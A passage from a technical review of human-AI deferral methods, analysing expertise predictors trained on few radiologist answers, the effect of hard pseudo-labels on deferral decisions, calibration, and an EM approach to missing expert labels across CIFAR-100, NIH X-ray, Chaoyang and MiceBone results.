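and gives more weight to precision. A predictor that always outputs "correct" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the expert's accuracy a, so it scores 1.25a/(1 + 0.25a). That is 0.918 for an expert who is right 90% of the time and 0.652 for one who is right 60% of the time. These constant scores are the proper starting point for reading the results, because they require no expert predictions at all.

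| Expert and predictor | 40 answers | 120 | 400 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H60:** always "correct" | at least 0.652 | same | same | same | same |
| FixMatch without embedding | 0.688 | 0.749 | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.827 |
| Embedding and support vector classifier | 0.745 | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.892 |
| Embedding and FixMatch | 0.797 | 0.841 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| **H90:** always "correct" | at least 0.918 | same | same | same | same |
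| FixMatch without embedding | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.939 | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Embedding and support vector classifier | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.942 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| Embedding and FixMatch | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.963 |

For the weaker expert, the predictor clearly learns something even from 40 answers, two per superclass, scoring about 0.8, well above the constant score. For the stronger expert, FixMatch scores 0.924 with 40 answers, which is hardly distinguishable from the score for always outputting "correct". That constant score is also 0.924 if H90's accuracy on superclasses is 90.7% rather than exactly 90%. CoMatch does better with 40 answers, scoring 0.948. With 120 or more, the two algorithms differ by no more than about 0.002 for either expert, so CoMatch's added complexity helps little except with the smallest samples.

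With 120 answers, the predictor scores 0.953 for H90 but still misses many of the expert's errors. If it never marks a correct answer as wrong, its recall is 1 and the score implies a precision of 0.942. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, it then catches about 45% of the errors. If it wrongly flags one correct answer in 20, the same score implies that it catches about 59%. Roughly half of H90's errors therefore appear in the artificial data as correct answers.

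The embedding accounts for much of the improvement over FixMatch alone. A support vector classifier, a standard method that separates two groups by the widest possible margin, uses neither unanswered images nor pseudo-labels. Given the same embeddings, it overtakes the semi-supervised predictors at 1,000 answers for H60. For H90, it is slightly behind at 1,000 answers and slightly ahead at 5,000. At 30 seconds an image, 1,000 answers take a little over eight hours, compared with one hour for 120, so a hospital that can spare a radiologist for one working day may not need FixMatch.

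With 5,000 answers, the support vector classifier reaches 0.892 for H60, while the semi-supervised predictors stay at 0.870. CoMatch without an embedding also outperforms them, with 0.876 for H60 and 0.966 for H90. This is probably because a single layer on top of the embedding can only learn a simple boundary. The embedding may also lack detail the predictor needs, because it comes from training on superclasses. That training does not require the network to distinguish seals from otters, even if the expert knows only one of them.

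### What the predictor learned about the radiologist

The scores for the radiologist follow a different pattern.

| Predictor | 4 answers | 12 | 40 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch without embedding | 0.570 | 0.726 | 0.564 | 0.834 | 0.873 |
| Embedding and support vector classifier | 0.599 | 0.869 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Embedding and FixMatch | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.922 | 0.920 |
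| Embedding and CoMatch | 0.886 | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.911 |

The support vector classifier catches up at about 100 answers and is ahead at 500. With 4 answers it averages only 0.599, with a standard deviation of 0.334 over the five seeds, so it must have failed badly in some runs. Hemmer and colleagues report that their predictors beat the supervised ones on the same embeddings by an average of 7.04% with fewer than 100 answers, but these failures inflate that average. The lead over the other supervised baseline, a small neural network, is about 2.4 percentage points.

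More surprisingly, the number of answers barely affects the method's own score, which is 0.907 with 4 answers and 0.920 with 500. Four readings are too few to learn where a radiologist errs, so nearly all of that 0.907 must come from predicting "correct" most of the time. Judging whether the predictor ever learned more than this requires the radiologist's accuracy, which Hemmer and colleagues don't state. If the radiologist is right 85% of the time, always predicting "correct" would score 0.876, which the method clearly beats. At 91% accuracy, it would score 0.927, equal to the best result in the table.

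Nguyen and colleagues used the same radiologist's answers in 2025 and reported that the radiologist was 99% accurate. A predictor that always marks the radiologist as correct would then score 0.992, far above every reported result. A predictor with a precision of 0.99 and a score of 0.927 would have to mark about 26% of the radiologist's correct readings as wrong.

However, the 99% figure doesn't fit Hemmer and colleagues' other results. They report that the systems beat both the radiologist and the classifier at every number of answers. But with 12 answers, two of the three deferral algorithms averaged 98.83% of their ceilings. A radiologist who is 99% accurate on the test images reaches at least 99% of any ceiling, because no ceiling exceeds 100%, so those two algorithms would have been less accurate than the radiologist alone.

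Agreement among radiologists on this finding is also poor. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.484 for airspace opacity between individual radiologists and the majority, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An accuracy of 99% would therefore be remarkable. The way the NIH labels were made may explain it. The radiologist was one of the three panel members whose review produced the ground truth, and when the members disagreed, they re-examined the image for up to five rounds while seeing each other's labels and notes. If the recorded answers come from a late round, they will match the ground truth almost automatically. Even first-round answers would match it more often than an outsider's would.

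An accuracy of about 91% fits the scores best and implies that the predictor learned almost nothing about where this radiologist errs. The small variation across seeds also suggests this. With 8 and with 12 answers, the standard deviation for FixMatch on embeddings was 0.00 percentage points, while the neural-network baseline varied by more than one point. A predictor that outputs "correct" for nearly every image would vary this little, but the evidence isn't conclusive because five runs that all reused one selection of X-rays would too.

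The smallest samples probably also contained little to learn from. If the radiologist is right 91% of the time, a random set of 12 answers has a 32% chance of containing no errors, and a set of four has a 69% chance. A predictor trained on a set without errors has no examples of the radiologist being wrong.

### How much of the benefit of deferral remains

With very few expert predictions, the three deferral algorithms performed almost as well as they did with a complete set. With 120 predictions on CIFAR-100, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 99.02% of its complete-set performance for H60 and 98.81% for H90. With 12 predictions on the X-rays, which take six minutes at 30 seconds each, it reached 99.12%. All three algorithms beat both the expert and the classifier in every experiment.

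Hemmer and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the classifier or the expert alone, so it is hard to judge how much of deferral's benefit these percentages represent. For H90, their description of the expert is enough to calculate an upper limit. H90 alone is right on at least 90% of images, so it reaches at least 90% of the ceiling. A system at 98.81% of the ceiling therefore keeps at most 8.81 of the 10 percentage points that deferral could have added, or 88%. If the ceiling is an accuracy of 95%, H90 alone reaches at least 94.7% of it, and the system keeps at most 77% of the benefit. The system would also be wrong on 6.1% of images, compared with 5% at the ceiling, which is over a fifth more errors. We can't calculate a useful limit for H60, because the classifier, whose accuracy is unknown, is probably better than the expert.

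The differences between predictors shrink when the predictors are used in a deferral system. With few expert answers, deferral systems built with the method beat those that used FixMatch or CoMatch without an embedding by 1.67% to 3.92% on average, depending on the algorithm and the expert. They beat systems that used a supervised predictor on the same embeddings by 0.06% to 2.10%. Most of the benefit again seems to come from the embedding, and for some algorithms FixMatch and CoMatch add almost nothing.

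The figures also don't show which deferral algorithm a hospital should choose. On the X-rays, the joint method reached 99.12% of its ceiling and the staged method reached 98.83% of its own. But the ceilings may differ by more than that gap, so the staged system could still be more accurate.

Hemmer and colleagues list no baseline that fills in every missing prediction as "correct" and trains the same deferral algorithm on the result. The hospital could do this without using any expert time. The system would defer far too often, but its accuracy may be quite good if the radiologist is better than the classifier. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the 99.12% is due to the 12 answers.

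### Accuracy gaps by gender and age

A predictor trained on a dozen answers may describe the radiologist well for some patients and badly for others. Hemmer and colleagues checked this on the X-rays. They measured the gender gap as the absolute difference in the system's accuracy between male and female patients. For age, they divided the patients into five groups and averaged the distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The table shows how much each gap changed, in percentage points, when artificial predictions replaced complete real ones, averaged over all the sample sizes from 4 to 500.

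| Deferral algorithm | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | −0.72 | +2.63 |
| Raghu and colleagues | −1.53 | +1.74 |
| Okati, De and Rodriguez | +0.29 | +0.80 |

They report no evidence that artificial predictions systematically amplify bias. That seems fair for gender, where two of the three gaps narrowed, but it is too reassuring for age, where all three widened. For two of the algorithms, the age gap grew by more than the roughly one point of overall accuracy that the method loses.

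The data cannot show whether the three increases are real or due to chance. The test set has about 470 images, so the five age groups average fewer than 100 each, and at 90% accuracy chance alone shifts a group's result by about three points. The increases are not independent evidence, since all the algorithms used the same patients and the same artificial predictions. A real effect is plausible, though, because a sample of four answers cannot include a patient from each of five age groups, and a sample of 12 may include only one patient, or none, from some groups.

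### Which images the expert answers

Hemmer and colleagues chose the images for the expert at random, with equal numbers from each class. A hospital can do the same because it already knows the ground truth, for example by drawing six X-rays with an opacity and six without. Balancing the classes helps when a finding is rare, since 12 images drawn purely at random might not include any cases. But it doesn't ensure that the sample includes any of the radiologist's errors, or patients of every age. The hospital could at least also balance the draw by age group, without taking more of the radiologist's time. Hemmer and colleagues suggest that a better choice of representative images could make their method more effective and new experts easier to add.

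When a new radiologist arrives, the hospital keeps the embedding but has to train a new expertise predictor on that person's answers, generate a new set of artificial predictions, and retrain the deferral system. Training the predictor is quick because it is so small. The method also models each expert separately, so one radiologist's answers don't reduce the number needed from the next. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues used versions of the method as a baseline for several experts. Their own method, which infers missing predictions while the deferral system trains, scored higher on every dataset with missing answers.

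## How errors in the predicted expert reach the deferral decision

F<sub>0.5</sub> measures how well an expertise predictor identifies the expert's correct answers, not how many extra mistakes the deferral system makes because of the predictor's errors. Many of those errors are harmless, because a wrong estimate lowers accuracy only if it changes who answers a case.

### How much a wrong estimate can cost

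Let c(x) be the probability that the radiologist is right about image x, and p(x) the probability that the hospital's fixed classifier is right. The best rule is to defer if c(x) ≥ p(x). The hospital has only the estimates ĉ(x) and p̂(x), so it defers if ĉ(x) ≥ p̂(x).

If both rules make the same choice on an image, errors in the estimates don't lower the system's chance of being right, however large they are. If the choices differ, that chance falls by |c(x) − p(x)|. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) proves the same for any number of experts. The avoidable error on a case is the best option's chance of being right minus the chosen option's.

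Suppose that the radiologist is the better choice for an image but the estimates favour the classifier. Then

$$c-p=(c-\hat c)+(\hat c-\hat p)+(\hat p-p)\;\le\;|\hat c-c|+|\hat p-p|$$

because the middle bracket is negative. Swapping the roles of radiologist and classifier covers the opposite mistake. Averaging over all images gives

$$\text{extra error}\;\le\;\mathbb E\,|\hat c-c|\;+\;\mathbb E\,|\hat p-p|$$

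If each estimate is off by five percentage points on average, the system makes at most ten more errors per 100 cases than it would with perfect estimates.

The true loss is usually smaller. If an image has c = 0.9 and p = 0.6, an estimate of ĉ = 0.7 is 20 points too low, but the system still defers and loses nothing. If c = 0.82 and p = 0.80, an underestimate of only four points reverses the decision, but the loss is just two points. Errors shared by the two estimates also cancel, so the decision stays the same if both are ten points too high. An estimation error causes a large loss only when c and p are far apart and the error is big enough to reverse their order.

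The bound refers to the radiologist's accuracy when the system is in use, so any change in behaviour after training counts as an error in ĉ.

### Six answers per class

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Hemmer and colleagues' predictor had six expert answers per class. Suppose the system can recognise images of one class, and the expert is right on 80% of them. The share of correct answers in a sample of n has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 16 percentage points for six answers and 4 points for 100. Collecting 100 answers for each of 20 classes would take almost 17 hours at 30 seconds an answer.

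Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of this class and the hospital knows this figure exactly. The system should defer, and it will if at least five of the six answers are correct, which happens with probability 66%. Otherwise it leaves the class to the classifier and loses ten points of accuracy on it. The average loss is about 3.4 points, well below the 13-point bound. With 100 answers, the system would make the wrong choice less than 1% of the time.

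A method with few answers therefore has to use answers on similar images from other classes. Pooling all 120 answers reduces the standard error to less than 4 points, but the pooled figure describes a class well only if the expert performs about equally on everything in the pool. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of X-rays with a support device and 70% of those without one, and the two kinds are equally common. If the embedding contains no information about the device, the best possible predictor outputs 80% for every X-ray. Each estimate is then ten points off, and collecting more readings doesn't reduce the error.

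The radiologist's errors may also depend on information outside the image, such as the patient's medical records, a case that Charusaie and colleagues allow for. Suppose the radiologist reads a certain kind of X-ray correctly only if the records mention an earlier infection, as they do for 70% of these patients. The errors then follow a strict rule, but a predictor given only the image can do no better than ĉ = 0.7.

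Even thousands of decisions per expert may be too few. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) simulated teams of nine fraud analysts who reviewed suspicious bank account applications. Each application went to one randomly chosen analyst, so each analyst made about 2,900 decisions. They trained one model on the whole team's decisions, with the analyst's identity as an input, so that it could learn from what the analysts had in common. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each analyst.

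Alves and colleagues tested how well the models ranked an analyst's correct decisions above the incorrect ones, using a score for which random guessing gives 0.5. Both kinds of model scored below 0.5 in the two settings where wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost least. In one of these settings, the system with the shared model did about as well as random assignment, with a cost of 0.79 per 100 cases against 0.80. In the other, it reduced the cost from 0.87 to 0.74. Alves and colleagues note that a system can still gain in such conditions by choosing the right cases for the classifier, whose accuracy they could estimate reliably.

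### How a 70% expert comes to look perfect

Hemmer and colleagues' method converts each estimated probability into a hard pseudo-label, either "correct" or "wrong", depending on which is more likely. This conversion adds an error that better estimates cannot remove.

If an expert is right on 70% of images of every kind and a predictor estimates this perfectly, "correct" is the more probable outcome for every image, so all 39,880 artificial predictions match the true label. About 84 of the 120 real predictions do too. The expert therefore appears to be right on (39,880 + 84)/40,000, or 99.9%, of the combined training data. If the classifier is right on 80% of images of every kind, it should handle every image, but the system defers them all to the expert and its error rate rises from 20% to 30%.

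The reverse happens with an expert who is right 40% of the time, on a task with many labels where the classifier is right only 30% of the time. The more probable outcome is now always "wrong", so the only correct answers left in the training data are about 48 of the expert's 120 real answers, and the expert appears to be 0.12% accurate. The system never defers, although the expert is the better choice on every image.

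The effect on joint training follows from Mozannar and Sontag's formula for the minimiser of their loss. In this formula, the deferral share is c/(1 + c), and each label's share is its probability divided by 1 + c. The table gives values calculated from this formula for both examples, not experimental results.

| Expert and classifier | Training data | Deferral share | Top label's share | Decision | System accuracy |
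|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | all real predictions | 0.412 | 0.471 | keep | 80% |
| 70% and 80% | 120 real, rest hard pseudo-labels | 0.500 | 0.400 | defer | 70% |
| 40% and 30% | all real predictions | 0.286 | 0.214 | defer | 40% |
| 40% and 30% | 120 real, rest hard pseudo-labels | 0.001 | 0.300 | keep | 30% |

Collecting more answers corrects the error very slowly. If the expert, who is 70% accurate, has answered a fraction f of the images, the expert's apparent accuracy is 1 − 0.3f. This falls below the classifier's 80% only when f exceeds two thirds, or about 26,700 of the 40,000 images.

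Hard pseudo-labels do no harm if the expert is right more than half the time and is better than the classifier, because the system should defer anyway. This might often be true of a radiologist who is right on 91% of X-rays, with no pattern to the errors. But the system would also defer to the radiologist on X-rays that the classifier has a 97% chance of getting right.

Staged training can use the predictor's probability directly, but this helps only if the probability is well calibrated, and FixMatch can distort it. A network trained on a few dozen answers can easily exceed FixMatch's 0.95 confidence threshold, and training on the resulting pseudo-labels then pushes its probabilities further towards 0 or 1. A predictor that always gave 0.7 would never pass the threshold, so it would produce no pseudo-labels.

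### Why simulated experts hide the problem

A second expert has the same average accuracy as the 70% expert, but is always right on seven of ten recognisable kinds of image and always wrong on the other three. Here c(x) is 1 or 0 on every image, so hard pseudo-labels are exactly right. If the ten kinds are equally common, a system with the same 80% classifier defers on the seven kinds the expert gets right and classifies the other three itself, for an accuracy of 94%. An experiment with this expert would therefore not reveal any problem with hard pseudo-labels.

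Most simulated experts in this field, including H60 and H90, are close to that extreme. Ramgolam and colleagues used experts who are always right on eight of ten classes and always wrong on the other two. They acknowledge that their method needs initial answers that are consistently right or wrong for each type of input. The small losses reported with such experts therefore provide little evidence about a radiologist who gets seven in ten similar X-rays right.

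Alves and colleagues criticise these experts as simplistic, because their skill depends on a single feature or on none. Their own analysts, like those in *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset built for learning to defer, have an error probability that varies smoothly with the features of each case. For a legitimate application, the probability that the analyst wrongly rejects it is

$$\sigma\big(\beta_0-\alpha\,u(x)\big)$$

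where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, u(x) is a weighted sum of the case's features, and β₀ sets the analyst's basic error rate. A similar formula covers missed fraud.

The parameter α controls how strongly the errors depend on the features. With β₀ = −0.85 and α = 0, the analyst errs on 30% of legitimate applications whatever their features, like the 70% expert above. Raising α to 1 makes the error rate 14% where u(x) = 1 and 54% where u(x) = −1. With α = 10, the rates at these two points are almost 0% and almost 100%. An experimenter could raise α from 0 to 10 while keeping the average accuracy fixed, to find the value at which hard pseudo-labels stop doing harm.

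### Two ways to keep the probability

One repair is to put the estimate into the loss as a weight. Where the expert's answer is missing, ĉ(x) takes the place of 1[m = y] in Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate:

$$-\log s_y(x)\;-\;\hat c(x)\,\log s_\perp(x)$$

If ĉ(x) equals c(x), this leaves the average loss at x and its minimiser unchanged, because c(x) is by definition the average of 1[m = y] over cases with input x. For the 70% expert, the deferral share returns to 0.412 and the system keeps the cases instead of deferring them.

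The other fix is to draw each pseudo-label at random, "correct" with probability ĉ(x) and "wrong" otherwise. For the 70% expert, about 27,900 of the 39,880 artificial predictions would then be correct, and random variation would change that share by only about 0.2 percentage points. Sampling works with any algorithm that needs a complete set of expert predictions, whereas soft weights require a change to the loss. But each draw is noisy, and a large network can memorise the noise. Drawing new labels in every pass through the data reduces this risk and brings the result close to that of soft weights.

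Both repairs depend on ĉ, which still comes from 120 answers however many artificial predictions the method generates. That is enough if the expert is equally accurate on every kind of image, because the pooled estimate has a standard error of about 4 points and would reach the classifier's 80% in only about one sample in a hundred. If the expert's accuracy varies, the estimates for each kind of image are much less certain, and soft weights carry their errors into the loss.

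Research on ordinary pseudo-labelling doesn't settle which version to use. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes hard labels as the dominant choice and reports mixed results for soft ones. Sampled labels match the truth less often, but they can expose a model to alternatives during training. Pushing the model towards certainty makes sense in ordinary classification, where an image usually has one right label, but the true probability that an expert is correct may be 0.7.

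The closest tests come from routing, where a system chooses which of several language models should answer a query. Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times and measure how often it is right. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers from each of six models for every training query, with five runs of each of five rewordings. The model that looked best changed from one sample to another for 97% of queries on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for 64.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Routers trained on summaries of the repeated answers generally did better than those trained on one answer per query.

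This result supports using soft weights rather than a single random draw, because one answer from a language model is a noisy but unbiased sample. It isn't evidence about hard pseudo-labels, which are biased. Lai and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for variable performance from their training target, so the improvement may not come from averaging alone.

*Switchcraft* (2026), a router for queries that require a model to call software tools, provides a more direct comparison. Its developers ran eight language models 20 times on every query and used the fraction of correct responses as a soft label to train the router. In this preliminary test, the soft labels made little difference to the learning problem because most fractions were close to 0 or 1. But in some datasets of longer conversations, 29–31% of the fractions were in the middle range. Soft labels should matter more for those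 datasets, and for human experts whose errors the input doesn't explain. Neither study used labels from an expertise predictor trained on a few human answers.

### Calibrated estimates of the expert's correctness

Both repairs need calibrated estimates, which means the expert should be right on 70% of the images with an estimate of 70%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the estimate and the share of images the expert actually gets right. Verma and Nalisnick measured it on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. They trained on complete expert predictions, whereas hard pseudo-labels would turn the 75% and 20% into 100% and 0%. The calibration error was 7.58% for Mozannar and Sontag's loss, with estimates above 1 capped at 1, and 3.01% for Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all loss.

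They repeated the comparison on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin lesion images. The expert was a neural network that also received patient information such as age and was right 74% of the time. The distance between the distributions of predicted and true error was 8.0 for the one-vs-all loss and 26.7 for the older loss. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, later traced the invalid estimates to the symmetry of the older losses rather than to the softmax itself. An asymmetric softmax loss also gives valid probabilities.

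Good calibration doesn't guarantee good deferral. The radiologist in the earlier example is right on 90% of X-rays with a support device and 70% of the rest. A predictor that outputs 80% for every X-ray is perfectly calibrated, yet each estimate is ten points off. If the classifier is right on 75% of both kinds, the system defers every X-ray and reaches 80% accuracy, while the best rule would reach 82.5%. Calibration error is at most E|ĉ − c|, the term in the bound, so a large calibration error proves that the estimates are poor, but a small one doesn't prove that they are good.

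Alves and colleagues found a similar mismatch between calibration and cost. When false alarms had a relatively high cost, the separate models were better calibrated than the shared one, yet the system with the shared model had lower costs per 100 cases (10.2 against 11.1 in one setting and 4.9 against 5.2 in the other). The lower costs may not be due to the shared model, because that system also used a solver to assign each batch of cases as a whole.

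A hospital with 120 answers can't check calibration in detail. If it sorts them into ten groups by estimated accuracy, each group has about 12 answers, which gives a standard error of 13 percentage points at an accuracy of 70%. But it can detect the failure caused by hard pseudo-labels by setting aside 30 readings, which take the radiologist 15 minutes. An expert who is 70% accurate would make about nine errors on those readings, while the artificial predictions would imply almost none.

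If the expertise predictor is overconfident, the hospital can use the same readings to rescale the predictor's probabilities. Temperature scaling, a common method for classifiers, divides the model's scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. It suits a separately trained expertise predictor because that predictor is an ordinary two-class classifier. Verma and Nalisnick knew of no comparable general procedure for the jointly trained softmax system.

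## Inferring missing predictions when several experts each label a part

Most hospitals have several radiologists, each of whom has read part of the archive. Their answers form a table with one row per X-ray, one column per radiologist, and many empty cells. The NIH chest X-rays have this form. According to Nguyen and colleagues, 22 radiologists each labelled only part of them, and the parts overlap little.

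A hospital could use the method of Hemmer and colleagues to fill in each radiologist's column separately, then train a deferral system on the completed table. Nguyen and colleagues instead estimate the missing entries during training, using the image, its true label and any answers from the other radiologists. Their method still needs the true label of every training image.

### A gate, a classifier and a model of each radiologist

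A gating model, or gate, replaces the rejector and gives each radiologist and the classifier a probability of being chosen for an image. Each radiologist j has an expert model f<sub>j</sub>, a network that predicts the answer this radiologist would give. The expert models are needed only for training, and afterwards the hospital keeps the gate and the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues connect these networks by assuming that the data for an image x arise as follows:

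1. Each radiologist j gives an answer m<sub>j</sub>, with probabilities f<sub>j</sub>(· | x).
2. The gate picks an option z, either a radiologist or the classifier, with probability g<sub>z</sub>(x).
3. The true label y is the answer of the chosen option.

The last step is included to reward the gate for choosing options whose answers match y. It isn't realistic, since choosing a radiologist doesn't determine whether a patient has an opacity.

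Training should maximise the probability of the recorded labels and answers. The choice z and the empty cells are hidden, so this probability is a sum over all their possible values. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit models with hidden quantities. The E-step uses the current networks to estimate probabilities for the hidden quantities, the M-step refits the networks to those probabilities, and the two steps alternate.

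For one image, the E-step computes

$$q(z=k)\;\propto\;g_k(x)\,\exp\Big(\mathbb E_q\big[\ln P(y\mid z=k,\,m)\big]\Big)$$

$$q(m_j=c)\;\propto\;f_j(c\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\mathbb E_q\big[\ln P(y\mid z,\,m)\,\big|\,m_j=c\big]\Big)$$

where ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total. The first line estimates which option was chosen, and the second estimates a missing answer. Each needs the result of the other, so the method goes back and forth between them ten times. It also treats the hidden quantities as independent of each other, which is known as a mean-field approximation.

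The M-step then adjusts the networks to increase

$$\sum_k q(z=k)\ln g_k(x)+\sum_{j\text{ recorded}}\ln f_j(m_j\mid x)+\sum_{j\text{ missing}}\sum_c q(m_j=c)\ln f_j(c\mid x)+\ln h_y(x)$$

where h<sub>y</sub>(x) is the classifier's probability for the true label. The gate learns from the estimated choices, the expert models learn from recorded and estimated answers, and the classifier learns from the ground truth. Between the two steps, Nguyen and colleagues can also adjust the estimated choices so that each expert's share of the work, and the classifier's, stays within set limits.

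### One E-step by hand

Suppose an X-ray shows an opacity. Radiologist A answered "no opacity", and radiologist B hasn't read the X-ray. The gate currently gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and the classifier 0.2. B's expert model gives "opacity" a probability of 0.7, and the classifier gives it 0.6.

Without softening, a wrong answer would give the true label a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by softening the recorded answers. In this example, the true label gets a probability of 0.9 if the expert's answer matches it and 0.1 if it doesn't. The example softens B's missing answer in the same way, although their derivation uses the expert model's output for missing answers.

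The weights for the three choices are

- A: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.040;
- B: 0.4 × exp(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1) = 0.4 × 0.466 = 0.186;
- classifier: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.120.

Dividing by their total of 0.346 gives B a probability of 0.538. The next step updates the prediction for B's missing answer. "Opacity" gets weight 0.7 × 0.9<sup>0.538</sup> = 0.661 and "no opacity" gets 0.3 × 0.1<sup>0.538</sup> = 0.087, so the probability that B would have said "opacity" rises from 0.70 to 0.88. Further passes change the numbers less and less.

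| | Before | After one pass | After ten passes | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen | 0.400 | 0.116 | 0.088 | 0.094 |
| B chosen | 0.400 | 0.538 | 0.647 | 0.623 |
| Classifier chosen | 0.200 | 0.347 | 0.265 | 0.283 |
| B would say "opacity" | 0.700 | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.858 |

With so few unknowns, Bayes' rule is easy to apply without the mean-field approximation, and the last column shows the result. Here the approximation is overconfident about B by about five percentage points.

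In the M-step, the gate learns to send fewer images like this one to A and more to B and the classifier. B's expert model trains on this image with a target of 0.906 for "opacity" and 0.094 for "no opacity". EM recalculates these probabilities whenever the image comes up again, so they can reflect anything B's expert model has since learned from other X-rays that B did read. A hard pseudo-label would have fixed B's answer as "opacity" for the rest of training.

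Nguyen and colleagues argue that errors made in a separate first phase can grow when the deferral system trains on them, and that training everything together avoids this. Joint training gives the system a chance to correct a bad estimate, but because the networks train on their own estimates, it can also reinforce mistakes.

### Why the missing answers drift towards the truth

In the example, B's estimated chance of being right rose after A made a mistake. It would also have risen, from 0.70 to 0.83, if A had been right. The method assumes that y is the answer of whichever option the gate chose. This raises the estimated chance that any missing answer matches y, as long as the gate might have chosen that radiologist.

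Some of this rise can be justified. If an X-ray is ambiguous, a laboratory result showing disease makes it more likely that a radiologist who knew the patient's history also saw disease. But if the opacity is obvious from the image, the hospital learns nothing new about B from the label, and the estimate for B shouldn't change.

The M-step then trains B's expert model on the raised estimate, and the next E-step raises it again. Only the images that B has read pull the model back. Suppose B is right on a random 70% of X-rays whose labels are obvious, and the estimated probability that the gate chose B stays at 0.5. With the softening used above, B's expert model settles at the accuracy p that satisfies

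$$p=(1-\mu)\times 0.7+\mu\,\frac{3p}{1+2p}$$

where μ is the share of B's answers that are missing. The solution is 76% when 30% are missing, 81% at half and 88% at 70%. If B has read 120 of 40,000 images, it is 99.9%, the same false impression that hard pseudo-labels create.

The size of this effect in practice depends on the softening and on how the gate changes during training. Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy for whole systems, not for the expert models, so their results don't show how far the models drifted. The calculation is still a reason not to assume EM would work with a few answers per radiologist.

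### The experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. They started with complete sets of answers and deleted some at random.

- **CIFAR-100:** two synthetic experts, each always right on ten of the 20 superclasses and wrong half the time on the other ten.
- **NIH X-rays:** the radiologist with 2,350 labels from the earlier experiments, with 20% of the training answers deleted.
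- **Chaoyang:** 6,160 images of colon tissue in four categories, labelled by three pathologists who are 91%, 87% and 99% accurate. Most of the tests left out the third.
- **MiceBone:** 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres in three categories, with eight annotators who are roughly 80% to 85% accurate.

The experiments compared EM with three baselines. The naive baseline never lets the gate choose an expert whose answer for an image is missing. The other two fill in the missing answers before deferral training starts by training a semi-supervised classifier to imitate each expert, using FixMatch in one baseline and MixMatch, a similar algorithm, in the other.

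The main measure is the area under the coverage–accuracy curve, which the table gives as a percentage. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier handles, and the area is the system's average accuracy over all coverages from 0 to 100%. The last column shows the result with no answers missing, when all four methods become the same algorithm.

| Data and number of experts | Missing | Naive | MixMatch | FixMatch | EM | Complete answers |
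|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 | 30% | 72.80 | 66.95 | 67.39 | 73.33 | 75.38 |
| | 50% | 70.83 | 66.80 | 67.27 | 72.13 | |
| | 70% | 67.68 | 65.52 | 66.52 | 71.19 | |
| NIH, 1 | 20% | 91.79 | 92.26 | 91.41 | 93.40 | not reported |
| Chaoyang, 2 | 30% | 87.48 | 86.90 | 86.86 | 90.50 | 89.49 |
| | 50% | 87.46 | 88.12 | 86.66 | 90.03 | |
| | 70% | 87.09 | 87.11 | 86.92 | 88.41 | |
| Chaoyang, 3 | 50% | 89.94 | 88.55 | 90.33 | 91.07 | not reported |
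| MiceBone, 8 | 30% | 79.67 | 81.02 | 81.87 | 83.48 | 79.58 |
| | 50% | 80.30 | 82.19 | 82.12 | 83.69 | |
| | 70% | 81.31 | 80.60 | 82.55 | 83.10 | |

EM has the highest score in every row. The CIFAR-100 results also support the earlier argument against hard pseudo-labels. On half of the superclasses the expert's errors are random, so no image feature can predict them. Filling in the missing answers with FixMatch or MixMatch did worse than ignoring the missing experts. Nguyen and colleagues explain this in much the same way, saying that similar images don't have similar answers here.

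But these baselines are probably weaker than Hemmer and colleagues' method. As described, they predict the expert's full answer instead of only whether it is right, and they don't use the embedding trained on the ground truth that accounted for much of that method's success.

Suppose a hospital sends cases at random either to the better of the two Chaoyang pathologists, who is 91% accurate, or to the classifier, which is 82% accurate. Accuracy averaged over all coverages is then 86.5%. Most of the baseline scores in the two-pathologist test are within a point of that, so those systems learned little about which cases to pass on. EM scores 1.9 to 4 points above the random-assignment average.

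Nguyen and colleagues give exact accuracies at a stated coverage only for Chaoyang with half the answers missing. With two pathologists and a target coverage of 50%, the classifier handled 54% of cases, and the system as a whole was right on 90.13%. Random assignment with the same shares would give about 85.6%. The better pathologist alone would be slightly more accurate than the system, but would have to read every case.

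With three pathologists and a target coverage of 25%, accuracy was 97.42%, and 46% of all cases went to the third pathologist. Dividing the human work evenly reduced accuracy to 96.35%. Sending every case to the third pathologist gives 99.42%, according to the slides for the method (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, *Probablistic learning to defer*). However, the ground-truth labels in Chaoyang are the majority vote of the same three pathologists, so the third pathologist helped to define them.

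### Better results with fewer answers

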